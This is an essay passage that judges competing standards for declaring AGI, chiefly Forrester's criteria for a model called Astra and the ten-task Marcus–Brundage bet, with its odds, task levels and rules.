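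Bach's demand does well on the first two questions. In 2002, Voss was already emphasising the ability to acquire new skills, and a system that needs vast amounts of data will struggle wherever data is scarce. But Bach asks for a machine that learns *much better* than people do, a standard no person could meet. Learning about as well as a person would be a fairer requirement.

People can also make the standard easier to meet. Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in August 2025, more than a year before Astra. It asked for software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. But its first stage, "competent AGI", only has to work effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision, which sounds a lot like narrow AI. Forrester then judged that Astra barely met the threshold for learning and called collaboration "the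 thin leg", but still announced that AGI had arrived. A critic who applied the criteria as loosely to declare a failure would have been accused of bias.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

When Marcus disputed Huang's claim, he pointed to ten tasks from a bet that he had made with Brundage on 30 December 2024. The bet covers what AI can do by the end of 2027. If it can do at least eight of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. On those terms Brundage should accept only if he thinks the probability, p, of eight successes is high enough that

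p × $2,000 > (1 − p) × $20,000

which means that p is above about 91%. Marcus and Brundage say that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Both also promised to make a donation of the same size if they won, so neither saves any money by being right.

They divide the tasks into three levels.

| Level | Tasks | Could most adults do them? |
|---|---|---|
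| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write a short biography or obituary without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours | Mostly, but few could write an obituary good enough for *The New York Times*, which is the standard |
| Experts | Write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | No |
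| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | No |

The rules of Marcus and Brundage's bet are in some ways more generous than those of the Metaculus question. They exclude ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task. A task can count without being demonstrated if the judges think it was feasible at modest cost, with a suggested figure of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Marcus and Brundage also left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in hardware.

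The list was public 20 months before Astra's release, so Marcus didn't invent it to exclude that model. Forrester accuses him of helping to write one definition of AGI, the ten-domain battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, and then shifting the debate to his harder list, but the bet came before the battery. Still, Forrester is right that in September Marcus had two published standards to choose from and used the harder one.

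Failing several of the tasks would also predict other failures that matter. A system that invents cases in a legal brief will probably invent things in other documents, and one that can't follow a film's plot may misread a dispute between colleagues. Failing to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay predicts much less, because almost everyone would fail at that and most people still do their jobs well.

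The list's biggest weakness is that it requires more than ordinary people can do. Only six tasks lie outside the hardest group, so a system needs at least two from that group to reach eight. No ordinary adult would come close to eight, and perhaps nobody who has ever lived could do it. One participant in gleem's thread doubts that most people could manage even the first four. That seems too pessimistic about films and video games, but it is fair about obituaries.

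Marcus and Brundage wrote that the tasks on their list came from two earlier essays by Marcus, which proposed criteria for AGI *and* for intelligence on a par with leading humans. They agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that fewer would be evidence against it. Losing a marathon, likewise, doesn't show that someone is unfit. The list is therefore a good guide to what would convince a sceptic, but falling short of it is a poor reason to deny that a system has general intelligence.

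Marcus wrote at Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Within days OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, which bears on two of the hardest. An unreleased model found the proof, but the bet's rule about separate systems is loose, so it might still count as a Nobel-calibre discovery. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, though, and the judges would have to decide. Astra translated the proof into Lean, which is a good start on the task about proofs, but a later clarification requires a system to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without failing on any.

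Astra's results on unfamiliar games also count towards the video game task, although ARC Prize's games are far simpler than most games people buy. The film task may be more revealing than any of these because most adults can do it. If a system could solve a famous problem in mathematics but still didn't know when to laugh at a film, Marcus would have a much better argument than if it had only failed to win an Oscar.
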